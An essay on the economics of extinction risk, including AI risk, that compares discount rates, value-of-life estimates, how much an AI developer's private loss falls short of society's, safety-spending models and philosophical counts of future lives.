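Executives with children may care about what happens after they die, which gives them a reason to fear extinction more than an ordinary death. Growiec and Prettner's model treats these two risks separately. Each year, people of every age have the same chance m of dying, and humanity has a chance M of going extinct. People discount future benefits only because they or their descendants might not be there to enjoy them.

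A purely selfish person values a benefit one year away at (1 − M)(1 − m) of its value today, where M is the annual probability of extinction and m is the annual probability of an ordinary death. Extinction and an ordinary death are the same to them because either one ends their consumption. For someone who cares about a whole dynasty, births can offset individual deaths. If b is the birth rate, their discount factor is (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b), which equals 1 − M when the dynasty's size is constant. A social planner who adds up everyone's welfare discounts at the same rate in the long run.

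The table uses an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, a 1% chance of individual death and a constant population.

| Decision-maker | Yearly discount factor | Value today of a benefit worth 100 in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish individual | (1 − M)(1 − m) | 58 |
| Head of a dynasty | 1 − M | 95 |
| Social planner, in the long run | 1 − M | 95 |

If consumption stays constant, the selfish person can expect about 91 years' worth of it, and the dynasty about 1,000 years' worth for each member. Caring about descendants therefore multiplies what a person stands to lose from extinction by about 11. Growiec and Prettner also consider a "selfish gene" version, in which births make up for only part of the loss from deaths because a child carries only about half of a parent's genes. Its discount factor lies between those of the selfish person and the dynasty.

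The head of a dynasty is as patient as the planner but considers the welfare of far fewer people. The world's population is 1.64 billion times the size of a dynasty of five. Love for their children can lead parents to look far enough ahead, but they still leave out other people's children.

Growiec and Prettner's paradox is that fear of extinction may weaken the motive to prevent it. If people come to believe that M is 1% instead of 0.1%, the dynasty and the planner value a benefit of 100 in 50 years at about 61 today, down from 95. They become less patient and have less reason to spend money now on protection that helps decades later. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the extinction risk itself.

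That exception may cover much of what matters, because the purpose of safety spending is to lower the risk. The model doesn't include a choice about how much to spend on prevention, so the paradox is an inference from the discount rate. It holds for measures that remove a fixed amount of risk. When M is 0.1%, the dynasty has about 1,000 years' worth of consumption ahead of it, so removing 0.1 percentage points of this year's risk is worth one year of consumption. The same reduction is worth only a tenth of a year when M is 1%, because only about 100 years' worth lies ahead. But removing all of this year's risk is worth one year in either case, since the larger risk makes up for the shorter future.

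### Whether developers expect to die

All these calculations assume that developers act on the risks they acknowledge. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* addresses the objection that nobody would build a machine that would kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that rivalry and money partly explain why developers proceed, but think such explanations are overdone. They point to inventors who harmed themselves by mistake. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded, and Thomas Midgley got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe.

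These cases show that danger to oneself does not guarantee caution. But they are not evidence of how often people are careless despite the danger, because Yudkowsky and Soares chose people who came to harm and left out the many engineers whose fear kept them safe.

The risks developers state are better evidence. Amodei has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%, which includes disasters short of extinction. Bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. The lower end of Amodei's range is 10,000 times that limit. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that some executives give such numbers without really expecting to die. If an executive says 10% but acts as if the risk were 0.1%, fear of death restrains them only a hundredth as much as it should.

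A smaller disaster might make the danger feel real, and Shah expected developers to learn from such failures. Tan predicts that these "warning shots" will not slow the race, because the winner's prize would be as large as before. Tan's argument is about incentives, while Shah's also depends on developers learning how to make systems safe. A smaller disaster could therefore lead to safer systems even if no one became more willing to wait.

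## The view that present deaths alone make the gap enormous

Some economists and philosophers leave future generations out of the sum and still find that nearly all of the loss would fall on people outside the company. They set the future-to-present ratio to zero, which leaves only the first factor of the multiplier, present people's loss divided by the private loss. At $10 million per life, the American figure that Jones uses, the deaths of everyone now alive would cost

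$10 million × 8.2 billion = $82 quadrillion

The loss from present deaths, about $82 quadrillion (82,000 trillion), is about 59,000 times $1.4 trillion, the lower estimate of Anthropic's value at its offer price. It is about 41,000 times the $2 trillion value the company reached the next day.

Adding the staff's 5,000 lives to the private loss, at $10 million each, raises it by $50 billion and lowers the multiplier only slightly, from 59,000 to about 57,000. The earlier count in lives gave a much higher multiplier of 1.64 million because it left out the company's $1.4 trillion in capital, which is worth as much as 140,000 lives at $10 million each.

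### A value per life for the whole world

Most people have far less to spend on safety than Americans do. World output per person is about $14,000 a year, a sixth of the American figure. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a set of slides on Jones's paper, cites estimates that the VSL rises by 5% to 10% when income rises by 10%. At the high end of that range, where the VSL is proportional to income, the world average VSL is about $1.7 million. At the low end, it is about $4.1 million.

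Richard Posner used a figure in this range. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* describes a talk in which he valued American lives at $7 million each but put the loss from an asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people worldwide at $3 quadrillion, or $2 million per life.

| Value per life | Loss to people now alive | Multiplier for a $1.4 trillion company |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $82 quadrillion | 59,000 |
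| $4.1 million | $33 quadrillion | 24,000 |
| $2 million | $16 quadrillion | 12,000 |
| $1.7 million | $14 quadrillion | 9,800 |

Adjusting for income therefore cuts the multiplier by up to a factor of six. Some people will object to valuing poor people's lives less than rich people's. Poor people pay less for the same safety because they have less money, though their deaths are no smaller a loss to them. The adjusted figures are right for predicting what the world would pay to avoid a risk, but a count of lives is better for anyone who thinks all deaths matter equally.

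### Posner's $600 trillion

In his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, Posner valued the loss from human extinction at only $600 trillion. Parson (2007) explains in *The Big One*, a review of the book, that this figure counts six billion deaths at $50,000 each, doubled to account for future lives. Present people account for half of the total, or $300 trillion.

The low value per life explains most of the difference from $82 quadrillion. Posner accepted the usual estimates of a few million dollars per life but divided them by 100 for risks of death below one in a million. Parson calculates that a more conventional value would raise the cost of extinction 40 to 100 times, to between $24 quadrillion and $60 quadrillion.

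Posner's method gives $600 trillion with his original inputs, but $164 quadrillion with today's population, $10 million per life and the same doubling for future lives. *The Black Hole Case* values future life at about $77 quadrillion per century, so counting four centuries of it gives more than $300 quadrillion.

Strangely, the hundredfold cut also makes two smaller disasters cost more than the death of all six billion people, because Posner used the full value per life for the smaller disasters and the reduced one for extinction. In his figures, a plague that killed 100 million Americans would cost $1 quadrillion ($700 trillion for the lives and $300 trillion for suffering and other harm), and the asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people would cost $3 quadrillion.

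Parson rejects all three of Posner's reasons for the cut. The first was that studies of risky choices do not cover such small risks, but they could hardly do so, since at $5 million per life a one-in-a-million risk is worth only $5. The second was that people ignore tiny risks, but people often overestimate a tiny risk if it is unfamiliar, dreaded or out of their control. For the third, Posner noted that the amount people will pay stops rising in proportion to the risk when the risk is large, and suggested that something similar might happen when it is very small. In the standard theory, however, the value per life becomes constant once the risk falls below about 1 in 1,000.

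Parson also criticizes how Posner used his totals. Posner divided yearly spending on a danger by the loss it would cause. The United States was spending about $4 million a year on asteroids, and dividing that by a loss of $3 quadrillion gives 1 in 750 million. The estimated yearly chance of such a strike was much higher, about 1 in 250,000, so Posner concluded that the country should spend more.

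This test ignores how much safety the extra money buys. If nothing can reduce a danger, the right amount to spend on it is zero, however terrible it is. Parson gives a more general rule for the case where each 1% increase in spending lowers the probability by a fixed percentage, a:

**Best spending = a × probability × loss**

Posner's test is correct only if a equals 1. If a is 0.1, the best amount to spend is a tenth of what the test implies. A multiplier of 59,000 therefore measures how little of the loss falls on the company, not how much anyone should spend on safety.

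Parson thinks cost-benefit analysis suits asteroids, where the main decision is how much public money to spend, better than colliders, where the only way to lower the risk is to restrict research. AI has elements of both, since companies can pay for more testing, but halting development would also be a choice about what kind of society people want. Posner did not analyze AI this way. He mentioned superintelligent machines in the book but set them aside because they would need decades of scientific progress.

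### Expected deaths from a particle collider

A dispute among physicists shows that an event with a tiny probability can still have a large expected loss. In 2000 Brookhaven National Laboratory started a collider that some people feared could produce a "strangelet", a particle that would turn the matter around it into more of itself until it consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this was impossible. They also calculated upper limits on the probability from the survival of the Moon and the behavior of stars.

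One group's main limit on the risk was 1 in 50 million over the collider's ten-year life, which the group called safe. Kent (2002), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that limit by the world's six billion people and got 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious limit allowed 60,000 expected deaths. An earlier version of that group's paper had called a limit of 1 in 5,000, or 1.2 million expected deaths, a comfortable margin of error. The group withdrew that description after Kent criticized it.

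These are upper limits, so the true risk could have been zero, and Kent accepts that it probably was. But he argues that the limits alone could not show that the experiment was safe. Standard risk analysis assumes that people are risk-averse, meaning they consider a gamble at least as bad as a certain loss equal to its average loss. On that assumption, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths, and nobody would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people.

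The head of the panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called it absurd to multiply the probability by the world's population. A better objection is that many people would prefer the gamble, because it would almost certainly kill nobody. Kent's comparison is convincing only to people who worry at least as much about a small chance of a huge death toll as about a smaller number of certain deaths.

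Kent then compares the limits with British policy on nuclear waste, which rejected any risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. To keep expected deaths the same, the limit for a disaster that kills everyone would be about one in a quadrillion per year. Kent reaches this figure before giving any weight to future lives.

AI falls far short of that standard. The lower median answer in the survey Leigh cites was a 5% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. Spread evenly over a century, that is about 1 in 2,000 per year, or 500 billion times Kent's limit. Some people would call that limit hopelessly strict and accept any new risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, which is roughly one in a billion per year. Even under the asteroid standard, 1 in 2,000 is 500,000 times too high. Kent replies to them that we would not excuse an industry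 that killed 10,000 bystanders a year just because far more people die naturally.

### How much to spend on AI safety

Jones asks how much people should pay to reduce the risk from AI if they care only about their own lives. He begins with Covid-19. Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and lost nearly 4% of a year's economic output, largely by cutting back their activity. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade. In an earlier paper, Jones and two colleagues estimated that society would give up 28% of a year's output to avoid Covid-19 deaths, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%.

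Lashkari questions the comparison with Covid-19 because people could count its deaths and the cost of avoiding them was fairly clear. The risk from AI is more speculative, and it is less clear what safety spending would achieve. He suggests comparing AI risk with climate change, on which the United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of its output.

In Jones's model, everyone pays into a common safety effort until a single moment of danger arrives. They either all die or live on with no further risk from AI. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

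**s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v**

where δ is the remaining probability of extinction, v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. This is close to Parson's rule, with η in place of a. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1% and a deliberately low η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

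Jones's full model starts with a 1% risk ten years away. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's national output would remove a quarter of it. He gives no weight to future people. Under these assumptions, it is best to spend 15.8% of output each year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Change from Jones's main case | Best share of yearly output |
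|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with random inputs, including initial risks from 0% to 2% and values per life from $5 million to $15 million. The best share averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in about a third, mostly those where the risk was low or money did little to reduce it.

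The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the value of life used to calculate it. Someone with an average share of US output, $85,000 a year, would pay about $134,000 over the ten years. In return, their risk of death would fall by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 version of the paper appears to compare this benefit with the satisfaction people lose in a single year, although they give up the money in all ten.

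The main case also fails a simpler test, because spending a full year's output would cost $85,000 per person and cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000. Safety spending would have to be a few times as effective as Jones assumes to be worth its cost to people who care only about themselves. This problem affects his recommended percentages, but not the multiplier or his estimate that an American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk.

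Jones calls his main case selfish, but it still requires cooperation, because everyone pays and benefits. He concludes that AI companies' decisions have huge externalities, and suggests that governments might tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research.

Lashkari asks whether safety spending can realistically be separated from AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how companies develop AI. If safety requires slower development, people also lose something by waiting longer for AI's benefits.

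### A cost-benefit case for governments

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the test that US agencies use for road safety and pollution. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using published estimates, they put an American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

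They propose a set of measures that includes better protective equipment, early detection of new diseases, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation for the United States has four steps:

1. A global catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's fewer than nine billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
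2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Because the benefit might come only after ten years, they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost even though the calculation counts only people in the United States. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the measures would be worth about $517 billion to them alone. Shulman and Thornley consider it more realistic to assume a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate. With those inputs, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

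The weakest input is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which is a judgment rather than a measurement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by arguing that the measures would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 worlds that fit what we know about ours. If the reduction were below about 0.08 points, the measures would not be worth their $400 billion cost to Americans now alive. Jones is far less optimistic about how much spending can reduce risk. In his main case, spending a year of US output, about $29 trillion, cuts the AI risk by 0.25 points. Shulman and Thornley's measures would achieve roughly 30 times as much per dollar, though they cover three dangers, including AI.

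Shulman and Thornley think that "longtermists", people who are especially concerned with how humanity's long-term future goes, should use this ordinary cost-benefit case when they advise governments. Many people do not accept that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. The longtermist argument also justifies policies that would get a democratic government voted out. If the loss of the future is vast enough, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on living people for a minuscule cut in risk. It might reduce pensions and medical care to fund underground colonies, or pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies.

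They also expect the ordinary policy to reduce existential risk almost as much, because the most effective measures already pass the test and later ones have less risk left to remove. Suppose an engineered disease has a 10% chance of starting to spread and, if it does, a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Halving either chance cuts the total by half a percentage point, but then halving the other cuts it by only a quarter of a point.

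Governments could still count citizens' concern for the future if they were willing to pay to protect it. If each American would give $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion. Shulman and Thornley think that would be enough to build extensive refuges where people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild.

### Counting years of life

Counting lives is crude because a child who dies loses more years than an elderly person. Gregory Lewis, in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), counts years instead. He assumed a world population of 7.6 billion, an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so people would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion in total. He calls this method very naive. It probably underestimates the total, since people who have reached 38 can expect to live beyond 70.5.

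The world's 8.2 billion people have about 267 billion years of life left in total. If a developer's 5,000 staff have 45 years left each, they would lose 225,000 years, so the multiplier is about 1.2 million. This is lower than the 1.64 million found by counting lives, because the staff have more years left than the average person. At the $129,000 per year of life used in *The Black Hole Case*, present people's remaining years are worth about $34 quadrillion, close to the $33 quadrillion in the earlier table.

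Lewis asked whether preventing extinction is a good use of money for someone with a person-affecting view. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century and a project that would cut it to 0.99% for $1 billion a year. He estimated an average cost of $9,200 per year of life saved, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. That is worse value than the best global health charities, but better than much of the extra health spending in rich countries.

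The result depends heavily on the assumed risk. One commenter on Lewis's essay assumed a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within 50 years, and that $1 billion of research would cut that chance to 9.9%. That works out to $125 per life saved, far below the $3,000 to $7,000 or more that the commenter gave for a leading malaria charity. Another commenter objected that many people, and most farmed and wild animals, may not have lives worth living. Lewis answered with surveys in which most people in nearly every country call themselves happy. On animals, he replied that people plausibly reduce the total number, even counting those in intensive farms, because they destroy wild habitat. If most animals' lives are bad, the extinction of humans alone could therefore make matters worse, though he considers such estimates very uncertain.

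### A total larger than the world's wealth

The $82 quadrillion total is about 160 times the roughly $500 trillion that the world's households own. Even at $2 million per life, it would be more than 30 times as much. Nobody could pay such sums, and some critics think they discredit the method. Mises Daily's *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006), a hostile libertarian review, calls even Posner's $600 trillion an unintentional reductio ad absurdum.

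The total is the price people put on a small risk, scaled up to a risk of 100%, and not an amount that anyone would actually pay. The amount people would pay to remove a small probability of extinction is the total multiplied by that probability.

| Risk of extinction removed | Payment per person at $10 million per life | World total at $10 million | World total at $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $10 | $82 billion | $16 billion |
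| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $8.2 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $82 trillion | $16 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $820 trillion | $164 trillion |

At either value per life, the world could afford to pay to remove a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. The shareholders of a $1.4 trillion company would lose $1.4 million on average from the same risk, so the multiplier of 59,000 is the ratio of two realistic sums of money.

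At a risk of about 1 in 1,000, the American value stops making sense for the whole world, because it implies that each person would pay $10,000 to avoid the risk, which most people could not afford. At $2 million per life, the payment for the same risk is $2,000 each, about a seventh of average yearly output per person. At a risk of 1 in 100, the American value implies that the world would pay more than all its household wealth. The income-adjusted multiplier of about 12,000 is therefore a better guide to what people would pay.

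As the risk grows and people spend more to reduce it, each further payment hurts more because they have less left to live on. Jones shows the effect by comparing the full model with a shortcut that ignores this and also understates how quickly the returns to safety spending fall. For a risk of 0.5%, the shortcut puts the best share of output to spend on safety at 10%, close to the full model's 8.3%. For a risk of 1%, it gives 40%, far above the full model's 15.8%.

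When extinction is certain, the method fails completely, and the loss can be counted only in lives or years. To prevent it, people could pay no more than everything they own plus what they could borrow against future income. Household wealth alone would give a multiplier of only about 360, but that reflects how much money people have rather than how much they would lose. If asked instead how much money they would accept in return for certain death, most people would refuse any sum.

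A high overall risk is less of a problem for the VSL than a large change in risk. If a safeguard lowered the probability of extinction from 10% to 9.99%, a change of 1 in 10,000, the usual VSL would still be a reasonable guide. In the standard theory, people facing a 10% risk of death would pay about 11% more than usual for that reduction, because money is worth less to someone who may not live to spend it.

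The VSL is also hard to apply to extinction because it comes from risks that people face separately. A worker who takes a dangerous job may die, but their family and friends live on. Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual, which we cannot learn from the wages of miners and roofers. Parents would presumably pay more to remove a risk that would also kill their children. Shulman and Thornley add that the EPA and the British Treasury have recommended higher values for cancer deaths than for accidental ones, because cancer is a worse way to die. They think deaths from nuclear winter and engineered pandemics should also be given higher values. Both points suggest that the standard VSL understates the loss to people now alive.

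The probability of extinction is also far less certain than the accident rates behind the VSL. Lashkari suggests that people may be ambiguity-averse, meaning they judge each option by the worst probability they consider plausible. If the plausible range runs from 0.1% to 2%, they would act as if the risk were 2%. In Jones's model, spending rises from nothing at a 0.1% risk to 23.2% of output at 2%, even though the multiplier is the same at both.

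## The view that most of the loss lies in the future

Valuing human extinction at $82 quadrillion, the price of present deaths alone, assumes that the disappearance of every later generation costs nothing. On the total view, that leaves out nearly all of the loss. The best-known argument for this comes from the last pages of a book of moral philosophy. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares three outcomes:

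1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compares peace, near-extinction and extinction, each worse than the last, and asks whether the step from peace to near-extinction or the step from near-extinction to extinction is larger. He expected most people to choose the first, a prediction researchers have since tested in surveys. He himself thought the second was "very much greater".

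### Parfit's argument

Extinction now would cut off almost all of civilization's possible history. Civilization began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If that whole span were a single day, less than a second would have passed so far.

Parfit's argument also depends on the survivors of the 99% war rebuilding, a premise he does not defend. If they never recovered, near-extinction would destroy nearly as much of the future as extinction would.

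Someone with a person-affecting view can accept both premises, since neither is about ethics. The disagreement is over why an empty future would be a loss. Classical utilitarians care about the total amount of happiness, which extinction would reduce enormously. Parfit cites Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, who thought the destruction of mankind would be by far the greatest conceivable crime. The utilitarian reason requires the total view, because most of the lost happiness would have belonged to people who will never exist.

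Other people see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care instead about what Sidgwick called "ideal goods", meaning the sciences, the arts and progress toward a just world. They also think extinction would be far worse than near-extinction, because the highest achievements probably lie ahead. Parfit's example is his own subject, ethics without religion, which many people have studied systematically only since about 1960. This reason does not require the total view, since a proof or a symphony can be valuable without adding to total wellbeing. But it assumes that achievements matter even if they benefit nobody who would exist anyway, so it too is incompatible with a strict person-affecting view.

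Part of the loss of the future may fall on people alive today. Leigh's lecture mentions parents who dream about their great-great-grandchildren and artists who imagine others building on their ideas. If extinction would make those hopes pointless, the parents and artists would bear that loss, so it counts as part of what people alive today would lose.

The two reasons also differ in how large they make the loss. Total happiness grows with the number of lives, so a billion years of it is worth a thousand times as much as a million years. Achievement may not grow that way, because if people would make most of the great discoveries in the next 10,000 years, the rest of the billion would add little. Nobody has a unit for comparing a future symphony with a present life, so the appeal to ideal goods also gives no ratio between future and present losses. The published counts of future lives are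 useful mainly to people who accept the total view or something close to it.

Parfit had serious doubts about the total view. Suppose 10 billion people each have a wellbeing of 100. Add another 10 billion, who have no contact with the first group, with a wellbeing of 50. Their lives are worth living and they harm nobody, so on the total view the world is now better. Next, suppose everyone's wellbeing becomes 80. The worse-off people gain 30 and the better-off lose only 20, which looks like another improvement. The world of 20 billion at 80 must then be better than the original 10 billion at 100. Repeating these steps leads to the claim that the best world of all is one with a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. He looked for a theory that would avoid it and solve several related problems, but admitted he had not found one.

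The argument that most of the loss from extinction lies in the future depends on the claim that adding happy people makes the world better. This is harder to believe than the claim that adding them does not make the world worse. But the weaker claim is not enough, because it allows that a world without those extra people would be no worse.

One way to modify the total view is to cap the value that extra people can add. Parfit considers a cap on the value of the number of people living in any one period, and rejects it because suffering would have no matching cap. If everyone in a large enough population were much better off than we are, but each life included some intense suffering, the uncapped suffering would outweigh the capped happiness, and this world would count as worse than ours. Because the cap applies to each period separately, it would also not limit the value that a longer future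 could add.

### The comparison in numbers

A war that killed 99% of the 8.2 billion people alive would cause 8.118 billion deaths and leave 82 million survivors. Killing the survivors too would add 82 million deaths. Measured by deaths alone, the step from peace to near-extinction is 99 times as large as the step from near-extinction to extinction. Anyone who thinks the second step is larger must be counting future losses.

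In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) assumes that a peaceful world would hold 10 billion people for a billion years, or 10 quintillion years of human life. In his model, the population recovers within a thousand years of the war that kills 99% of people, and a little under 8 trillion years of life are lost. Extinction would mean losing more than 9 quintillion years beyond that, over a million times as much.

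The speed of the recovery hardly matters, because even a million years would be only 0.1% of the billion. Whether the survivors recover at all matters much more, and Pettigrew assumes that they do. Suppose instead that they rebuild with probability r and otherwise die out. Near-extinction then removes a share 1 − r of the expected future, and killing the survivors removes the remaining share r. When the future is vast, the deaths themselves barely affect the comparison, so the loss from killing the survivors is about r ÷ (1 − r) times the loss from near-extinction.

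| Chance that survivors rebuild | Step to extinction ÷ step to near-extinction |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

The chance of recovery would have to be above 99.9999% to get Pettigrew's factor of a million. Parfit's claim that the difference is "very much greater" therefore requires great confidence that the survivors would recover, however many future years are at stake. The survivors of a hostile AI system might be less likely to recover than the survivors of a war, because the system would still be there.

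The multiplier for extinction avoids this problem. It compares extinction with humanity carrying on, so it covers both steps together.

### Counts for a future on Earth

The number of future lives is the average population multiplied by the number of years humanity has left, divided by the average length of a life. The population is less controversial than the time left. Most population forecasts, and most estimates of how many people the Earth can support, are within a factor of ten of today's 8.2 billion. Estimates of the time left range from under a million years to a billion.

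Our World in Data assumes that humanity will last as long as a typical mammal species, about a million years. Humans have existed for 200,000 years, which leaves 800,000. With 11 billion people alive at any time and lifespans of 88 years, that comes to 100 trillion future lives, or about 12,000 for every person now alive.

In *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021), Toby Newberry of the Global Priorities Institute, a research center at Oxford, reaches the same total in a slightly different way. He assumes 11 billion lives per century for a million years, which he treats as a conservative estimate. He takes the million years from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Dividing the total by today's population gives a ratio of about 10,000.

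Several kinds of evidence bear on Ord's million years, but they all concern natural dangers and don't show how long a species with nuclear weapons or advanced AI will last. Newberry cites Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who reasoned from the age of our species that the natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year. If the risk were much higher, humans would be unlikely to have lasted this long. Earlier human species survived for about 970,000 years on average, and mass extinctions have happened once every 30 to 100 million years.

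In his 2007 paper on extinction, the economist Jason Matheny assumed that if humanity avoids preventable extinction this century, it will last as long as *Homo erectus*, a close relative. That would leave about 1.6 million years, enough for about 130 trillion people at today's population if each lives 100 years.

A widely repeated estimate of the cost of extinction, $150 quintillion, uses a much larger count of future lives. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* takes the figure from Bryan Walsh's 2019 book *End Times*, which used a report by the Global Challenges Foundation. The estimate assumes that humanity will last another 50 million years, that 3 quadrillion people will be born in that time, and that each life is worth $50,000. The article gives no population, but 3 quadrillion births over 50 million years is 60 million a year, which would sustain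 about 4.8 billion people living to 80.

This estimate uses Posner's price of $50,000 per life, a fortieth of the $2 million that would be reasonable for the world as a whole. Even at that lower price, the loss of $150 quintillion is about 100 million times Anthropic's $1.4 trillion.

The article then says that spending up to $750 trillion a year to prevent an asteroid strike, more than nine times the world economy, would make economic sense, and calls this preposterous. The figure is a hundred times too high because it treats 0.000005% as 0.000005. A strike every 20 million years is a yearly chance of 0.000005%, and multiplying that by $150 quintillion gives $7.5 trillion. This is about 7% of world output, and it would be worth paying only for a defense that removed the risk completely.

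The longest estimate of humanity's future on Earth is Parfit's billion years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes a population of a billion over that time, which gives 10^16 (ten quadrillion) lives. An older Wikipedia article, *Human extinction*, credits this count to Parfit, but his book gives only the billion years. Pettigrew's population of 10 billion would raise the count to 10^17.

### Space and digital minds

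Counts that include other planets are far larger, because the Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Newberry assumes that a civilization using all of the Sun's output could support two billion times as many people as the Earth, or about 20 quintillion. He assumes it would last between one million years and the Sun's remaining five billion years, and uses 2.5 billion as the average. These figures give roughly 10^27 lives.

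Digital people, meaning conscious minds that run on computers, would raise the total again. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so Newberry divides 1% of the Sun's output by that figure and estimates that the Solar System could support about 10^23 digital people, several thousand times the number of biological people it could support. He extends the method to every galaxy that humanity could ever affect and gets 10^54 digital lives. These estimates assume that such minds are possible and that their lives matter as much as human ones. He infers that they are possible from surveys in which most experts expected machines to match human abilities, though he grants that a capable machine need not be a person in the moral sense.

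Bostrom has published several estimates of how much life the future could hold. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he argues that on many theories of value even a small cut in existential risk has enormous expected value. The Wikipedia article relays his figures of at least 10^34 years of biological human life in the reachable universe and 10^54 years if people can live on computers. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* updates an estimate from his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", giving at least 10^35 biological lives, with a billion per century around each star, or 10^58 digital ones. Newberry points out that a billion per star is below almost every estimate of how many people the Earth alone can support.

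In the table, each future life counts the same as a present one. Where the source gives only years, each future life is assumed to last a century. The ratio is the number of future lives divided by 8.2 billion.

| Source | Population | Duration | Space or digital minds | Future lives | Future-to-present ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our World in Data | 11 billion | 800,000 years | Neither | 100 trillion | 12,000 |
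| Newberry, using Ord's duration | 11 billion | 1 million years | Neither | 100 trillion | 12,000 |
| Matheny's duration | 8.2 billion | 1.6 million years | Neither | 130 trillion | 16,000 |
| RealClearScience | Not given | 50 million years | Not given | 3 quadrillion | 370,000 |
| Bostrom (2013) | 1 billion | 1 billion years | Neither | 10^16 | 1.2 million |
| Newberry | 20 quintillion | 2.5 billion years | Space | 10^27 | 10^17 |
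| Bostrom (2013) | Not given | Not given | Space | 10^32 | 10^22 |
| Bostrom (2014, updating 2003) | 1 billion per star | Not given | Space | 10^35 | 10^25 |
| Bostrom (2013) | Not given | Not given | Both | 10^52 | 10^42 |
| Newberry | 10^44 | 2.5 trillion years | Both | 10^54 | 10^44 |
| Bostrom (2014, updating 2003) | Not given | Not given | Both | 10^58 | 10^48 |

Counting years of life instead of lives would make the ratios two or three times as large, because people now alive have only about 32 years left on average. That change is small compared with the differences between the rows.

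Even at the smallest ratio of future to present lives, 12,000, present people account for less than 0.01% of the total loss. For a developer with 5,000 staff, including 100 trillion future lives would raise the multiplier from 1.64 million to about 20 billion.

### Possible lives and expected lives

Most of these are counts of people who could exist. Newberry makes this point about Bostrom's figures, which show how many lives the universe has room for and not how many it is likely to hold. Extinction today would destroy only a chance of those lives, because humanity might die out later anyway or never leave the Earth. An expected count allows for this:

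**Expected future lives = the sum, over every future year, of births in that year × the chance that humanity survives until then**

Leigh builds the same correction into an economist's formula for the value of the future:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) × u(c_t) × S_t dt

Here u(c_t) is the wellbeing people get from consumption in year t, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts later years. S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. A recession lowers consumption for a few years, but extinction sets S_t to zero permanently. Counts of possible lives set S_t to 1 for the whole period and ρ to zero.

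The expected number of future lives can remain very large even after weighting by probability. If the chance of filling the Solar System is one in a million, Newberry's 10^27 lives become 10^21 expected lives, still ten million times the count for the Earth alone. His own expected total across all the scenarios he considers is about 10^30 lives.

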